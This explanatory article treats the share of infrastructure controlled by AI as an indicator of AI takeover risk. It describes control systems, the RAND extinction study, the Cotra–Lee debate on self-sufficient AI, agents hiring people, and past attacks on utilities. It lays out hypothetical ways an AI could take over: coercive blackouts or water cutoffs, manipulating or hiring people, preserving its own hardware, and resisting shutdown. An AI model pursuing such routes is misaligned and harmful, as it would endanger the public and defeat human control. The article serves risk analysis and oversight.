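# Measuring how much physical infrastructure AI systems can control, as an indicator of takeover risk

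## How software moves machinery, and where AI comes in

Waterworks, power stations, warehouses and factories depend on computers that read instruments and send commands to equipment. Engineers call these computers and their networks operational technology (OT), as distinct from office information technology (IT). AI systems have begun to do some of this work, from spotting worn bearings to choosing how hard a pump should run. Researchers can track how much of this equipment AI systems control as one indicator of the risk of an AI takeover.

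An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems hold decisive power over human affairs and people can no longer stop, correct or replace them. AI systems could seize this power, or people could gradually hand it over and later find they cannot take it back. The nearest term in recent policy writing is "loss of control". In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a paper from the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) define it as a hypothetical state in which an AI system departs so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or undo the results. They distinguish losing control *to* AI, where people cede decisions bit by bit, from losing control *of* AI, where a system gets round the measures meant to contain it. Loss of control is a wider idea than takeover, because it includes cases where one company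 loses control of one system and people outside the company might never notice.

### One command through a waterworks

A town might draw its water from a hilltop tank, which a pump fills from the treatment works below. A sensor in the tank measures the depth and sends the figure to a controller, a rugged computer in a cabinet near the pump, often a programmable logic controller (PLC). The controller stores a target value, called the setpoint, of say four metres. When the depth falls below the setpoint, the controller's program calculates a response and sends a command to an actuator, the part that does the physical work, which here is the motor that turns the pump. The water rises, the sensor sends a new reading, and the controller adjusts again.

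This cycle is a control loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that one turn of such a loop can take from milliseconds to minutes, and that people may be unable to keep up with the timing some processes need. The tank's loop is closed, meaning the result of each command feeds into the next, and nobody approves the commands individually. An open loop follows fixed settings whatever the result, and in manual mode people do everything. Closed-loop control without human approval is old and ordinary, so a machine running unattended is not by itself evidence of AI.

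Human operators work one level above the controller. In a control room, a supervisory system (SCADA, for "supervisory control and data acquisition") collects readings from the tank and dozens of other sites, perhaps every five seconds or every minute, and shows them on a screen. If the operator expects a hot afternoon and types in 4.5 metres, the system sends the new setpoint to the controller, which brings the tank to that level. Loops can also be stacked, so that the output of one becomes the setpoint of the next. For example, a demand forecast can set the target tank level, which in turn determines the pump speed. Whoever sets the top target controls all the loops below it without operating the equipment directly.

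A safety system protects the equipment if the depth sensor sticks or somebody asks for more water than the tank can hold. It has its own sensors, logic and means of stopping the pump, and it brings the equipment to a safe state when a limit is passed. Fully engineered safety systems are found mostly in chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites; a small waterworks may have little more than a float switch that cuts the motor. NIST explains that engineers traditionally kept safety systems physically separate from the ordinary controls, but some modern designs let the two communicate or put both in a single device. Physical separation limits the harm that a careless operator, an intruder or an AI system can do through the ordinary controls, and it does so more reliably than a shared device.

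### The layers of a plant

An OT failure can endanger lives, damage equipment and halt production, whereas an IT failure in an office mainly interrupts business. Restarting a machine is a normal fix in an office but may be unacceptable in a plant, where engineers schedule outages days or weeks ahead. OT also stays in service far longer. NIST gives a typical life of 10 to 15 years for OT components and three to five for office components, while *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a paper from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four federal departments and agencies, describes OT life cycles of decades. Many controllers now in use are therefore older than the AI systems that might one day command them.

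Official guidance usually describes a plant using the Purdue model, which divides it into numbered layers, from the machinery at the bottom to the company's offices at the top. According to the PERA website, Ted Williams led the work behind the model at Purdue University's automation laboratory. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber-security agencies, used it in their December 2025 guidance on AI in OT, written with seven partner agencies. The table shows their examples alongside the waterworks.

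| Level | In the waterworks | AI uses listed by CISA and ASD's ACSC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Depth sensor, valves, pump motor | Source of readings for training models |
| 1 | Controller beside the pump | Small pre-trained models that detect faults, balance loads or help hold a safe state |
| 2 | SCADA and operator screen | Early signs of equipment trouble, with alerts to operators |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision and archive of readings | Maintenance forecasts; recommendations to operators |
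| 4 and 5 | Company offices and business networks | Language models and agents for business processes; analysis of plant data |

The agencies place predictive models mainly at levels 0 to 3 and large language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. This puts the most general systems furthest from the machinery, but that is limited reassurance. The list mixes potential uses with established ones, so it doesn't show what is actually deployed, and the level at which software sits is a poor guide to what its output does. A language model in head office moves the pump every time an engineer types its suggestion into the control system, while a fault detector inside the pump's own controller may never move anything.

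### How isolated plants joined the network

Early OT had little in common with office computing. It ran on specialised hardware, used its makers' own protocols and was isolated from other systems. Cheap standard networking then replaced the proprietary kind. Connecting the systems let managers see production figures at their desks and let engineers diagnose a fault at a remote pumping station without driving there. NIST links the later move to cloud services to the pursuit of business agility and lower costs. By April 2026, CISA was describing once isolated or manually operated systems as increasingly interconnected and remotely operated.

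AI gives operators another reason to connect OT devices to the internet. Some devices now come with AI built in, and CISA and ASD's ACSC say these may need an internet connection to work. They advise buyers to ask whether the vendor's product can run on site without one, and to keep the ability to turn off its AI features.

A plant can be connected to a network without accepting commands from it. NIST recommends a buffer zone between the company network and the plant, and some owners fit one-way gateways that let readings out but nothing in. A plant shown on a diagram as "connected to the cloud" may therefore only be sending out readings. Owners can also wrongly believe that a pump is isolated. In a July 2026 alert to water utilities, CISA warned that cellular modems fitted by operators, vendors or contractors may not appear in any records.

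Many controllers cannot check who sent the commands they receive. Their designers assumed that anyone on the network belonged there, which was reasonable when networks didn't extend beyond the site. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, reported in February 2026 that CISA had found many owners still using industrial protocols without basic authentication, although secure versions have existed for more than two decades. Cost and the fear of interrupting supply deter owners from switching, according to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*. Some owners put a gateway in front of old equipment to check who is sending commands, but this protects only the equipment the gateway covers. This matters for measuring AI control because an AI system may be able to operate equipment it isn't permitted to use. For example, a company's policy may forbid the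 system to operate a pump whose controller cannot enforce that policy.

### What counts as AI control

Definitions of AI in this field are broad. CISA and ASD's ACSC use one from US law that covers any system whose predictions, recommendations or decisions influence real or virtual environments. They also count ladder logic, the simple rules that PLCs have run for decades, as an AI technique. By that definition, the tank's original controller was already AI, and AI has been running industry for decades. Their term "AI-enabled OT system" covers any OT system with at least one AI component, so it puts a plant where a model forecasts bearing wear in the same class as one where a model controls the pumps. This breadth suits security guidance, which has to cover every component that might fail, but it makes the definitions unsuitable for counting what AI controls.

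AI-mediated control is a more useful unit. It means any arrangement in which an AI system's output helps determine what physical equipment does. The pump can illustrate four such arrangements.

In the mildest case, the AI only reads the pump's vibration and tells the staff that a bearing is wearing out. The agencies analyze a similar example, in which a maintenance model can read plant data but cannot write to anything. Such a model can affect the pump only if a person believes its report and acts on it.

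Next, the AI recommends 4.5 metres for the afternoon, and the operator accepts or declines. The operator formally keeps the decision, though perhaps not in practice. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes a grid operator who is short of time and weary of alarms, and who accepts an unsafe recommendation because it looks procedurally correct. The case is invented, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens, but it shows why effective authority, meaning who or what decides in practice, needs separate attention from formal responsibility.

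In a third arrangement, the AI itself changes the setpoint within limits that engineers have fixed, say between three and five metres, while the controller still runs the fast loop. If the controller or the safety system enforces the limits, the AI cannot exceed them just by sending a different setpoint, but limits that exist only in the AI's instructions work only if the AI follows them.

Finally, the AI may write the controller's program. It then decides how readings become commands and what limits the program applies, unless a separate safety system also enforces those limits. An agent that loads its own code has much more control than one whose code an engineer reviews before loading. Hardware can keep a person involved. For example, NIST advises owners to leave the physical key on a PLC in the "Run" position except during programming.

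CISA and ASD's ACSC give advice on most of this range. They say an AI's recommendations should go through the plant's usual procedure for changes, and they advise caution when AI directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice. Where AI rewrites control logic, the design should include points at which a person steps in. The agencies also tell owners to expect devices with AI capabilities for "engineering and modifying control". This is a forecast about the fourth arrangement, and they don't estimate how common it is today.

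The kind of AI matters as well as the arrangement. Infrastructure engineers have used statistical forecasting, optimisation and machine learning for many years, typically with each model doing one job, such as predicting tomorrow's demand for water. Thapa and colleagues distinguish these narrow tools from what they call frontier AI, meaning large general-purpose systems, including language models, that adapt to context, reason across different sorts of information and use other software as tools. An AI agent also starts actions on its own. Language models usually have some randomness built in, so the same question can produce different answers. This makes them an awkward fit with controllers, which people value for doing the same thing every time. The agencies conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

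A faulty demand forecaster can leave a town short of water, but it cannot intend the shortage or do anything except forecast. Takeover concerns are about general-purpose systems, which can carry out a plan across many tools. A measure that combined these with single-purpose systems would mostly count old optimisers. The measure cannot simply exclude those optimisers, though, because an agent that sets an optimiser's target controls whatever the optimiser controls. Guidance on these issues is still incomplete. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) opened a revision of the OT guide in January, and the proposed changes include new or expanded material on AI, machine learning and cloud services.

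### Indicators, indications and the questions behind them

During the Cold War, American intelligence analysts listed events that might precede an attack, such as troop deployments and build-ups of equipment, and then looked for them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues apply this method to AI. They define an indicator as a development, specified in advance, to watch for, and an indication as evidence that the development is occurring. For the waterworks, an indicator might be that a general-purpose AI system changes setpoints in a public water supply without a person approving each change. A documented case at one utility would be an indication.

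It would be an indication even if the utility had asked for the arrangement and was pleased with it. The Institute's own list has seven indicators, all of which concern how an AI system behaves: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation (competent pursuit of a goal the designers did not intend) and drift in a model's behaviour. None measures how much machinery the system could move if it behaved badly, and that amount can grow through proper decisions by plant managers.

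Control also has several parts, which need to be assessed separately. After intrusions at American water utilities in 2026, the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reported that the extent of the harm depended, among other things, on whether the affected controller ran equipment or only monitored it, and on whether staff could switch to manual operation. Similar access led to different results, so several questions apply to any AI system and any piece of equipment. What can the system get a command to, with or without permission? Who or what decides in practice that the command goes out? What does the command change in the pipes, wires or machines? How long does the change last? Can people take control back, by hand if necessary?

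## Why control of physical systems matters to an AI takeover

Whether an AI system can move a pump bears on takeover only if a takeover depends on moving things. The case for thinking so has four steps:

1. To take power and keep it, an AI system must bring about physical effects. At the least, its computers have to keep running, and people have to be unable or unwilling to switch them off.
2. It can bring about physical effects only through machines or through people.
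3. Networked infrastructure and robots supply the machines.
4. So the more of this machinery AI systems control, the greater the risk of a takeover.

The conclusion would justify counting AI-controlled valves and breakers, but it depends on the steps before it. The phrase "or through people" is the most problematic part of those steps.

### What a takeover has to achieve physically

AI systems run on chips, in buildings that people own, guard, power and repair. An AI might gain a lot of influence without controlling any of these directly, for example by advising ministers, holding money or running a company. But a court order or a bank balance keeps a data centre open only if guards, engineers and police act on it, so an AI with this kind of influence still needs physical effects and gets them through people. If everybody is content to keep the data centre running, the AI needs only the physical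 work that already happens there every day, such as supplying power and making repairs.

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by RAND, an American research organisation, examines whether an AI could kill every human being and leaves aside whether one would try. Michael Vermeer, who wrote it with Lathrop and Moon, explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they began from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out. They tested this hypothesis on nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, they found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with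 nuclear weapons, but could not rule out extinction from an engineered pathogen. They judged that extreme heating could in principle end humanity, but found it unclear what part AI would play.

The study's list of requirements is more useful for measuring physical control than its conclusions are. To cause human extinction, an AI would need four things: the objective of doing so, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping without their noticing its purpose, and the ability to keep operating with no people to maintain it. Vermeer says the attempt would fail if any one were missing.

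The phrase "control of physical systems" is less precise than it sounds. Vermeer writes of gaining control, while the report, as quoted in The Sociable, describes an ability to "integrate with key cyber-physical systems", meaning machinery that computers run. A model that only reads a plant's sensors is in some sense integrated with the plant but doesn't control it. The report is clearer about what an AI would need before it could act at all, which in the pathogen case is either human help or generally capable robots.

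The Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that extinction is too narrow a test, because people who seize power seldom kill everyone they want to rule. The group's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 per cent of the country's nine million, and led the Netherlands to surrender. The group adds that an AI that had taken control could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time.

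The Rotterdam example supports a weaker conclusion than the group draws from it. German troops were already in the Netherlands when the city was bombed, and they occupied the country for five years. A small number of deaths was enough to force a surrender because an army was ready to enforce it. An AI without an army or a substitute for one could frighten a government into surrendering but then have no way to enforce the terms.

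The general criticism is still valid without the example, though it applies more to how people might use the study than to the study itself. A reader commenting on the group's essay pointed out that RAND had deliberately limited the study's scope, and Vermeer says that a global catastrophe or the collapse of society would not have counted as extinction. His four requirements are therefore conditions for extinction, and a takeover could succeed without meeting all of them. An AI that leaves people alive can use their labour, so it doesn't need to be able to operate without them. It would still need some control over physical systems, but which systems and how much control would depend on what it uses them for.

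### Disrupting, holding and sustaining

An AI could use control of the waterworks in three ways, the first of which is coercion. If it could stop the pump and keep it stopped, it could threaten to leave the town without water unless people did what it wanted. This requires only the ability to make the pump fail, which is usually easier than making it work. But people will comply only if they know what the AI is demanding, believe that giving in will end the disruption, and prefer giving in to sending someone to start the pump by hand. A large or long disruption makes compliance more likely, though it is hard to say how large or long it would need to be.

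An AI could also keep the pump running and prevent anybody else from running it. Taps would still work, but the AI would have the power to decide who gets water, and the staff would have no way to take the plant back. Physically holding a site works in a similar way but needs different equipment. A pump controller can withhold water from a neighbourhood, but it can't bar a door or stop an engineer from walking in with a spanner. An AI would need armed machines or loyal people to do that.

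The last use is to sustain the AI's own hardware. A data centre needs electricity, cooling, spare parts and eventually new chips. If the town's water cools the data centre, the AI needs the pump to work. It also needs somebody or something to make, deliver and install new bearings for the pump. Sustaining hardware takes a far wider range of work than disrupting a supply, and that work must continue for as long as the hardware runs.

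These uses can undermine one another, because an outage large enough to coerce a government might also shut down the AI that caused it. Suppose an AI runs in a data centre powered by the regional grid, and it blacks out the region to put pressure on a government. Batteries and diesel generators keep its chips running for a while. Then the generators need fuel, which arrives by lorry from depots that also need electricity, and the crews who would repair a failed generator have no working phones and have families to look after. The RAND report describes the same difficulty in its pathogen case, where the infrastructure that AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died, but a blackout could have that effect without killing anyone.

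An AI that depends on the grid could still attack or threaten it without losing power for long. It could black out one region while running in another, keep copies of itself in several countries, or run in a data centre with its own power station. It could also threaten a blackout without causing one, or cause only a brief one. How quickly abandoned equipment would fail is also uncertain, since solar panels need less attention than a coal plant, and a warehouse of unused chips could supply replacements for years. An AI that could achieve its goal with a single act, and did not need to survive afterwards, would have no reason to protect its own power supply. Dependence on the grid therefore gives an AI a strong reason to avoid a total and indefinite shutdown, but only a weak reason to avoid smaller acts of coercion. To judge the danger, an analyst needs to know which breakers an AI could open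 and which of those feed its own computers.

### Machines that could do without people

Infrastructure contains many machines, but most do only one job. A waterworks controller, for example, can empty a tank but cannot dig up a burst main. An AI that controlled networked infrastructure could therefore disrupt a supply, or keep control of it until something broke, but repairs would require more versatile machines. RAND has treated hostile control of both kinds of machine as a possibility to prepare for. In the scenario for one RAND exercise, an AI exerts control over robots, drones and the control systems for water and power, and a separate RAND paper warns that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving hostile AI. Whether such robots could keep an AI's hardware running is a separate question, which Ajeya Cotra has done the most to make precise.

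In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposed a milestone she calls a completely self-sufficient AI population. This population includes AI systems and the chips, power stations, factories and robots that support them. It is self-sufficient if the AI systems could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died.

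To keep running without human help, AI systems would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace the machinery they run on. They could at first run more copies on existing chips by making their software more efficient. After that they would need more hardware, which means mining quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers into chips, and building data centers and power stations. To grow further, they would have to find substitutes as materials ran short and cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry.

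Under this definition, self-sufficiency depends on which jobs AI has been given as well as which jobs it can do. An AI that could run a power station would not be self-sufficient if people had kept that job. Cotra regards this as an advantage, because she expects companies to hand over such jobs soon after AI can do them, and anyone who disagrees has a real disagreement with her about the future. Because self-sufficiency depends partly on who operates which machines, an observer could also, in principle, track it from year to year.

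In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra says she thinks there might be a self-sufficient AI population within five years, and that there will more likely than not be one within ten. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks this is far too soon, and his median forecast is 50 years. He puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10 per cent, and the chance that it never arrives at 10 or 20 per cent.

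Lee's main reason is that machines spread slowly even when they work. Six years before the conversation, he watched Starship's delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown since, but its robots still aren't everywhere, and he can't think of a hardware breakthrough they lacked. Self-driving taxis took years longer than he expected to go from handling 99 per cent of cases to being good enough. Humanoid robots are much further behind. Their hands lack the touch and precision of human hands, and a robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor isn't worth buying. Even after somebody builds a good prototype, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce hundreds of millions of cheap, durable copies.

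Lee also doubts that AI would know enough. Chip factories rely on thousands of workers who know which settings a particular machine needs, and much of this knowledge isn't in textbooks. If everybody in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and manuals behind, Lee argues, the rest of humanity might need decades to start the factories again.

Cotra thinks software limits robots more than their bodies do. Manufacturers already make humanoid robots in the thousands or tens of thousands, and better AI could make those bodies useful. She sees unwritten knowledge as less of an obstacle, because companies can profit by training AI on it. For example, AI companies want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make, so automating chipmaking would be profitable. She also thinks more capable systems could read the manuals, do a task badly at first and improve by trial and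 error. Very capable AI might even skip humanoid robots, she adds, by inventing microscopic, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee agrees that enough smart AI would probably find a way, but thinks it could take decades.

Cotra and Lee disagree less about AI's mental abilities than about how soon it would have the robots and factories it needs. Cotra said Lee would not be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, and he did not dispute this. Lee's examples come from lunch deliveries, where margins are thin, and from taxis, which need permission to use public roads. They may be a poor guide to an industry that is desperate for output and, as Cotra stresses, not much regulated. But self-sufficiency also requires work well outside that industry. Lee mentions mining, logging, climbing telephone poles and crawling under buildings to connect cables, and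 the incentive to automate those jobs is weaker. When Clara Collier, who ran the conversation for Asterisk, raised this problem, Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would take over the remaining jobs together. Cotra's forecast, at least on the robot route, depends heavily on such robots arriving.

Lee and Cotra agree on much of the evidence that would settle the question: how many humanoid robots factories make, what they cost, how often they break and how good their hands are. Lee gives particular weight to humanoids because he expects specialised machines to do 95 to 99 per cent of the work in many jobs and a person to do the rest. Rapid progress in robotics without many humanoids would therefore suggest to him that people were still essential. Cotra would give more weight to automation of any kind, as long as it took over more of the work of making and powering AI.

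#### Counting the people an AI population needs

In the same conversation, Cotra proposed measuring how many people it takes to keep the AI population going, which does not depend on anyone's forecast. She would like someone to work this out by mapping everything that goes into producing and running AI, so that researchers could then watch the number shrink. She guesses it is now in the tens of millions. She thinks it matters a good deal whether the number is a million, 100,000 or 1,000, because an AI might plausibly coerce or win over a few thousand people.

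Counting the people still needed shows changes that other measures would miss. Cotra has since proposed, also in Planned Obsolescence, measuring how far an industry's output would fall if all the people left. In every major industry, the answer has always been 100 per cent. It will stay at 100 per cent until machines alone can produce anything at all, a point she calls "adequacy". Before then, the number of people needed could fall from tens of millions to a few thousand without changing this measure.

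The number would be hard to calculate, however, and hard to interpret. A thousand needed people might be easy to replace if they carry boxes from one robot to another, or almost impossible to replace if they repair the machines that print chips. Cotra suggests that AI could make skilled workers easier to replace by directing unskilled people through cameras and earpieces. Lee agrees that such a society might be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, but he thinks it would take tens of millions of people, not a thousand. Part of his reason is geography, since a mine in Chile that needs a person for 1 per cent of the work needs that person to be in Chile.

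The number would also be a poor measure of an AI's ability to coerce people. An AI could black out a city while still needing tens of millions of people. Cotra herself thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control of it while depending on people for important physical work. An AI would need to be self-sufficient to survive without humanity, but self-sufficiency is too demanding a test of whether it could rule.

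### People as the AI's hands

An AI might need hardly any machines to rule if people did the physical work for it. Human rulers already rely on other people to carry out their orders for money, from loyalty or out of fear. The operators of a waterworks have access to the building and know how to run the pump. If an AI could get them to follow its instructions, it would not need access to the controller, and even a careful inventory of AI-controlled equipment would show nothing unusual. The Existential Risk Observatory made a similar argument against RAND, that an AI with money could hire people to do whatever it needed. Cotra likewise expects that a hostile AI might manipulate or coerce people into building the infrastructure that would later let it do without them.

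Since February 2026, AI agents have been able to hire people through RentAHuman, a marketplace where jobs can be posted through a website or directly by software. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers the 303 listings that were publicly visible on 20 February. Software connections had posted 99 of them, and the median price was $25 per worker. This shows that the software channel is in use, but not that AI systems decided to hire anyone, because a person can post a job through a software connection or supervise an agent that does. The site labeled the requester as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 posted through software, so its labels don't help identify which hiring decisions AI systems made.

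Later in the year, YeckehZaare (2026) looked at what the jobs involved in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*. Searches on 31 May returned 779 genuine task listings, all but one from RentAHuman, and 48.5 per cent involved some action in the physical world. By then, 72 listings labelled the requester as an agent or bot and 676 as a human. The 72 came from only 20 displayed names. Users or platforms supply the labels, so they cannot show who was behind a job.

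Many listings also don't lead to finished work. Requesters had cancelled 404 of the 779 listings that YeckehZaare examined. In Mehta and Deshkumar's sample, 35 of the 37 listings marked as completed showed no filled worker places. Workers seem to be plentiful, since RentAHuman advertises more than 787,000 profiles. But Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, earned nothing when he offered his services for two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material for an AI start-up, and sent him ten messages within 24 hours when he hesitated. Two similar marketplaces were almost empty when YeckehZaare checked them again in August. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, concludes that researchers need to repeat the RentAHuman measurements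 on other platforms and at other times before anyone can say how common the practice is.

Better evidence comes from Andon Labs, a company that put AI agents in charge of shops. It began with a vending machine in the offices of the AI company Anthropic, then opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Sweden. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the café's lead agent advertised for a barista, screened applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. In San Francisco, an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay, so Luna's authority over them depends on a company that people own. Much of the account comes from the company's co-founder, Lukas Petersson, who has a business to promote.

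The café shows how a count of machines can understate an AI's influence. Petersson joked that nobody has found a software connection for a coffee maker. The agent therefore controls no coffee machine, and an inventory of AI-controlled equipment would record zero for the café, even though a person the agent hired makes the coffee. An AI that chose a power station's staff would have a similar kind of influence over the turbines.

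Machines are still worth counting because they follow commands at once, in large numbers and without needing a reason. People can refuse, ask questions, resign or tell a reporter, so an AI that needed thousands of accomplices would have trouble keeping its plans secret. A person who will deliver flowers for $110 may not be willing to lock colleagues out of a control room. An AI could coerce people who refuse, but it would first need some hold over them, such as control of their water or electricity. Managing people also takes skill that AI agents have lacked. When about 25 journalists at Fortune gave Vendo, another Andon Labs agent, dozens of requests at the same time, it lost track of orders and recorded purchases it had not made.

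Machines and people are also partial substitutes. Each job that a machine takes over leaves an AI with one fewer person to persuade, pay or threaten. If an AI still needed tens of millions of people, it would have to keep the cooperation of a large part of society, but if it needed only a thousand, something more like a criminal gang would be enough. Automation therefore reduces the human help that a takeover would require, which is the best reason to measure control of machinery even if people remain the most likely to do an AI's physical work.

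A useful measure therefore also has to cover how many people take instructions from AI systems, and which of them have access to the controls. AI-mediated control already includes operators who work the equipment on an AI's advice, but it excludes an electrician who was hired by an AI agent and doesn't know what the job is for.

### Handing over control by choice

A takeover need not begin with a hostile act. *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes two ways AI could cause catastrophe. Machine learning could make people much better at getting what they can measure, while harm to whatever they cannot measure slowly accumulates. Training could also produce systems that try to expand their own influence, and these might come to dominate and then cause a sudden breakdown. Christiano argued that catastrophe would probably not come from a powerful,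 malicious system surprising its makers.

A water company is a good example of how AI could gain control slowly. The company can measure pressure, energy bills and complaints, so it has good reason to give more authority to an AI that improves all three. It is harder to measure whether the staff could still run the plant without the AI, and nobody is billed if they lose that ability, so each increase in the AI's authority looks justified by the company's own figures.

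In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano described where this could lead, imagining people delegating work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. By then, he said, people would have made a collective system far more powerful than themselves. They would have no other way of getting the work done, and the system could stop them if they tried to reverse the change. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) gave the gradual route its current name. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, published by Imagining the Digital Future and written by one of Kulveit's co-authors, presents this route and a sudden "rogue AI" event as two ways for humanity to lose all power and go extinct. It says that such an outcome could be more likely than not.

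On this route, the growth of AI control is itself the loss of human control, as well as a source of tools for a later attack. The final step of the argument, from more AI control to more risk, therefore seems almost true by definition, though it still needs two qualifications.

The takeover risk from AI control of infrastructure depends partly on how many separate AI systems hold that control. If a hundred water companies use a hundred unrelated AI systems, AI controls a lot of water, but no single system controls more than one company's share. Adding the shares together makes sense if the systems would act together, or if they all take instructions from the same vendor or model. Christiano's picture of a collective that resists being rolled back assumes some such connection. Without one, a rising total could mean many small risks of failure and no greater risk of takeover. *Strengthening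 Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that the risks from unintended failures rise as AI becomes embedded in essential infrastructure. Such failures are a good reason for concern, but they give an AI lasting power only if people are then unable to correct them.

The other is reversibility. A water company that lets an AI choose the level in its tank, but has operators run the plant by hand every month, could take back almost all of that control in an afternoon. Suppose it drops the monthly practice to save money, and the operators who remember how to run the plant by hand retire over the next ten years. The company can then no longer switch off the AI without cutting off the town's water. A survey of permissions would still show no growth in AI control, because the AI's permissions haven't changed.

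## When access to a control system has produced physical disruption

An AI system that can send commands to a town's water pump might not be able to cut off the town's water, because the tank may hold a day's supply and an operator may notice the problem and start the pump by hand. People have been interfering with control systems since at least 2000, and these incidents show how often access led to physical change. Officials and investigators blame people for the incidents, not AI systems, but an AI system would face the same equipment.

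Access to a control system is the ability to read from it or send it commands. A physical effect is a change in the process that the equipment runs, such as a lost supply or a damaged machine. In the waterworks, an intruder who reads the depth of the tank has only access. An intruder who erases the operators' screens has damaged computers, and repairs may take weeks, but the pump keeps running. Stopping the pump is a physical effect, though residents will notice only if the tank runs dry before somebody restarts it. News reports use phrases like "attack on a water system" for all of these, so the useful facts about an incident are what changed in the process, how many people or machines the change affected, and how long it lasted.

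### Lost services

Between February and April 2000, Vitek Boden interfered with sewage pumping stations in Maroochy Shire, a coastal district of Queensland, on at least 46 occasions. The interference sent about 800,000 litres of raw sewage into parks, creeks and the grounds of a hotel. Boden had worked for the company that installed the stations' controls, and the council had rejected his job application. Engineers at first mistook the interference for faults in a new system, which helps explain how one man kept it going for more than two months. A court sentenced him to two years in prison.

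A much better-resourced group caused the next loss of a public service. On 23 December 2015, it took about 30 substations offline at three electricity distributors in Ukraine. Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), a study of Russian operations against Ukraine, reports that 230,000 people lost power for six hours. A US government alert gives a figure of about 225,000 customers, and since a customer is usually a household or a business, the number of people was probably higher. Either way, the outage affected a small part of the country, which Maschmeyer puts at less than 1 per cent of the population and about 0.015 per cent of a day's electricity use. Staff restored supply by switching to manual control, but two months later US officials reported that all three companies were still operating under constraints.

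Shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016, the same group cut off a substation near Kyiv. This removed 202.9 megawatts, which Maschmeyer estimates could supply around 600,000 typical Ukrainian households, though this is not a count of the homes that lost power. The grid company, which had learned from the previous year's attack, switched to manual control and restored all power in 75 minutes. Dragos, an American industrial security company, concluded that the intruders' software could also have done lasting damage to equipment if a mistake in the software hadn't stopped that part from working. In 2020 the US Justice Department charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over both power cuts.

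The longest loss of an essential service in these cases was in Lviv, in western Ukraine. In January 2024, an attack on the city's heating company left more than 600 apartment buildings without heat for almost two days in sub-zero weather. Dragos published the case that July, using information from Ukraine's security service.

In April 2025 somebody fully opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, in western Norway. About 500 extra litres of water a second flowed out for roughly four hours until staff noticed and closed the valve. Nobody was hurt, and the river below could have carried about 40 times as much. In August, Beate Gangås, the head of Norway's police security service, blamed pro-Russian hackers and said such operations aim to spread fear.

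### Damaged and halted machines

Stuxnet was software that sabotaged centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. An antivirus company found it in June 2010. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has acknowledged responsibility.

Much of what outsiders know about the damage comes from the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) reported that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, and inferred that the machines had broken. This model often broke, but not usually in such numbers, so the paper proposed Stuxnet as a possible cause. The plant had about 9,000 centrifuges, and Iran went on stockpiling enriched uranium, according to *Stuxnet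 rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (Dawn, 2011), a newspaper report of the group's later findings.

International inspectors also found all enrichment at Natanz halted on 16 November 2010, and it was running again by the 22nd. Albright, Stricker and Walrond's *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* (2010) called the halt mysterious and asked whether Stuxnet was responsible. By the end of 2011, Albright and Stricker's *Iran's Nuclear Program in 2011* judged that Iran had largely recovered and that Stuxnet had "likely" destroyed the 1,000 machines. The damage in the most famous case of physical sabotage by software is therefore inferred from how many machines Iran replaced.

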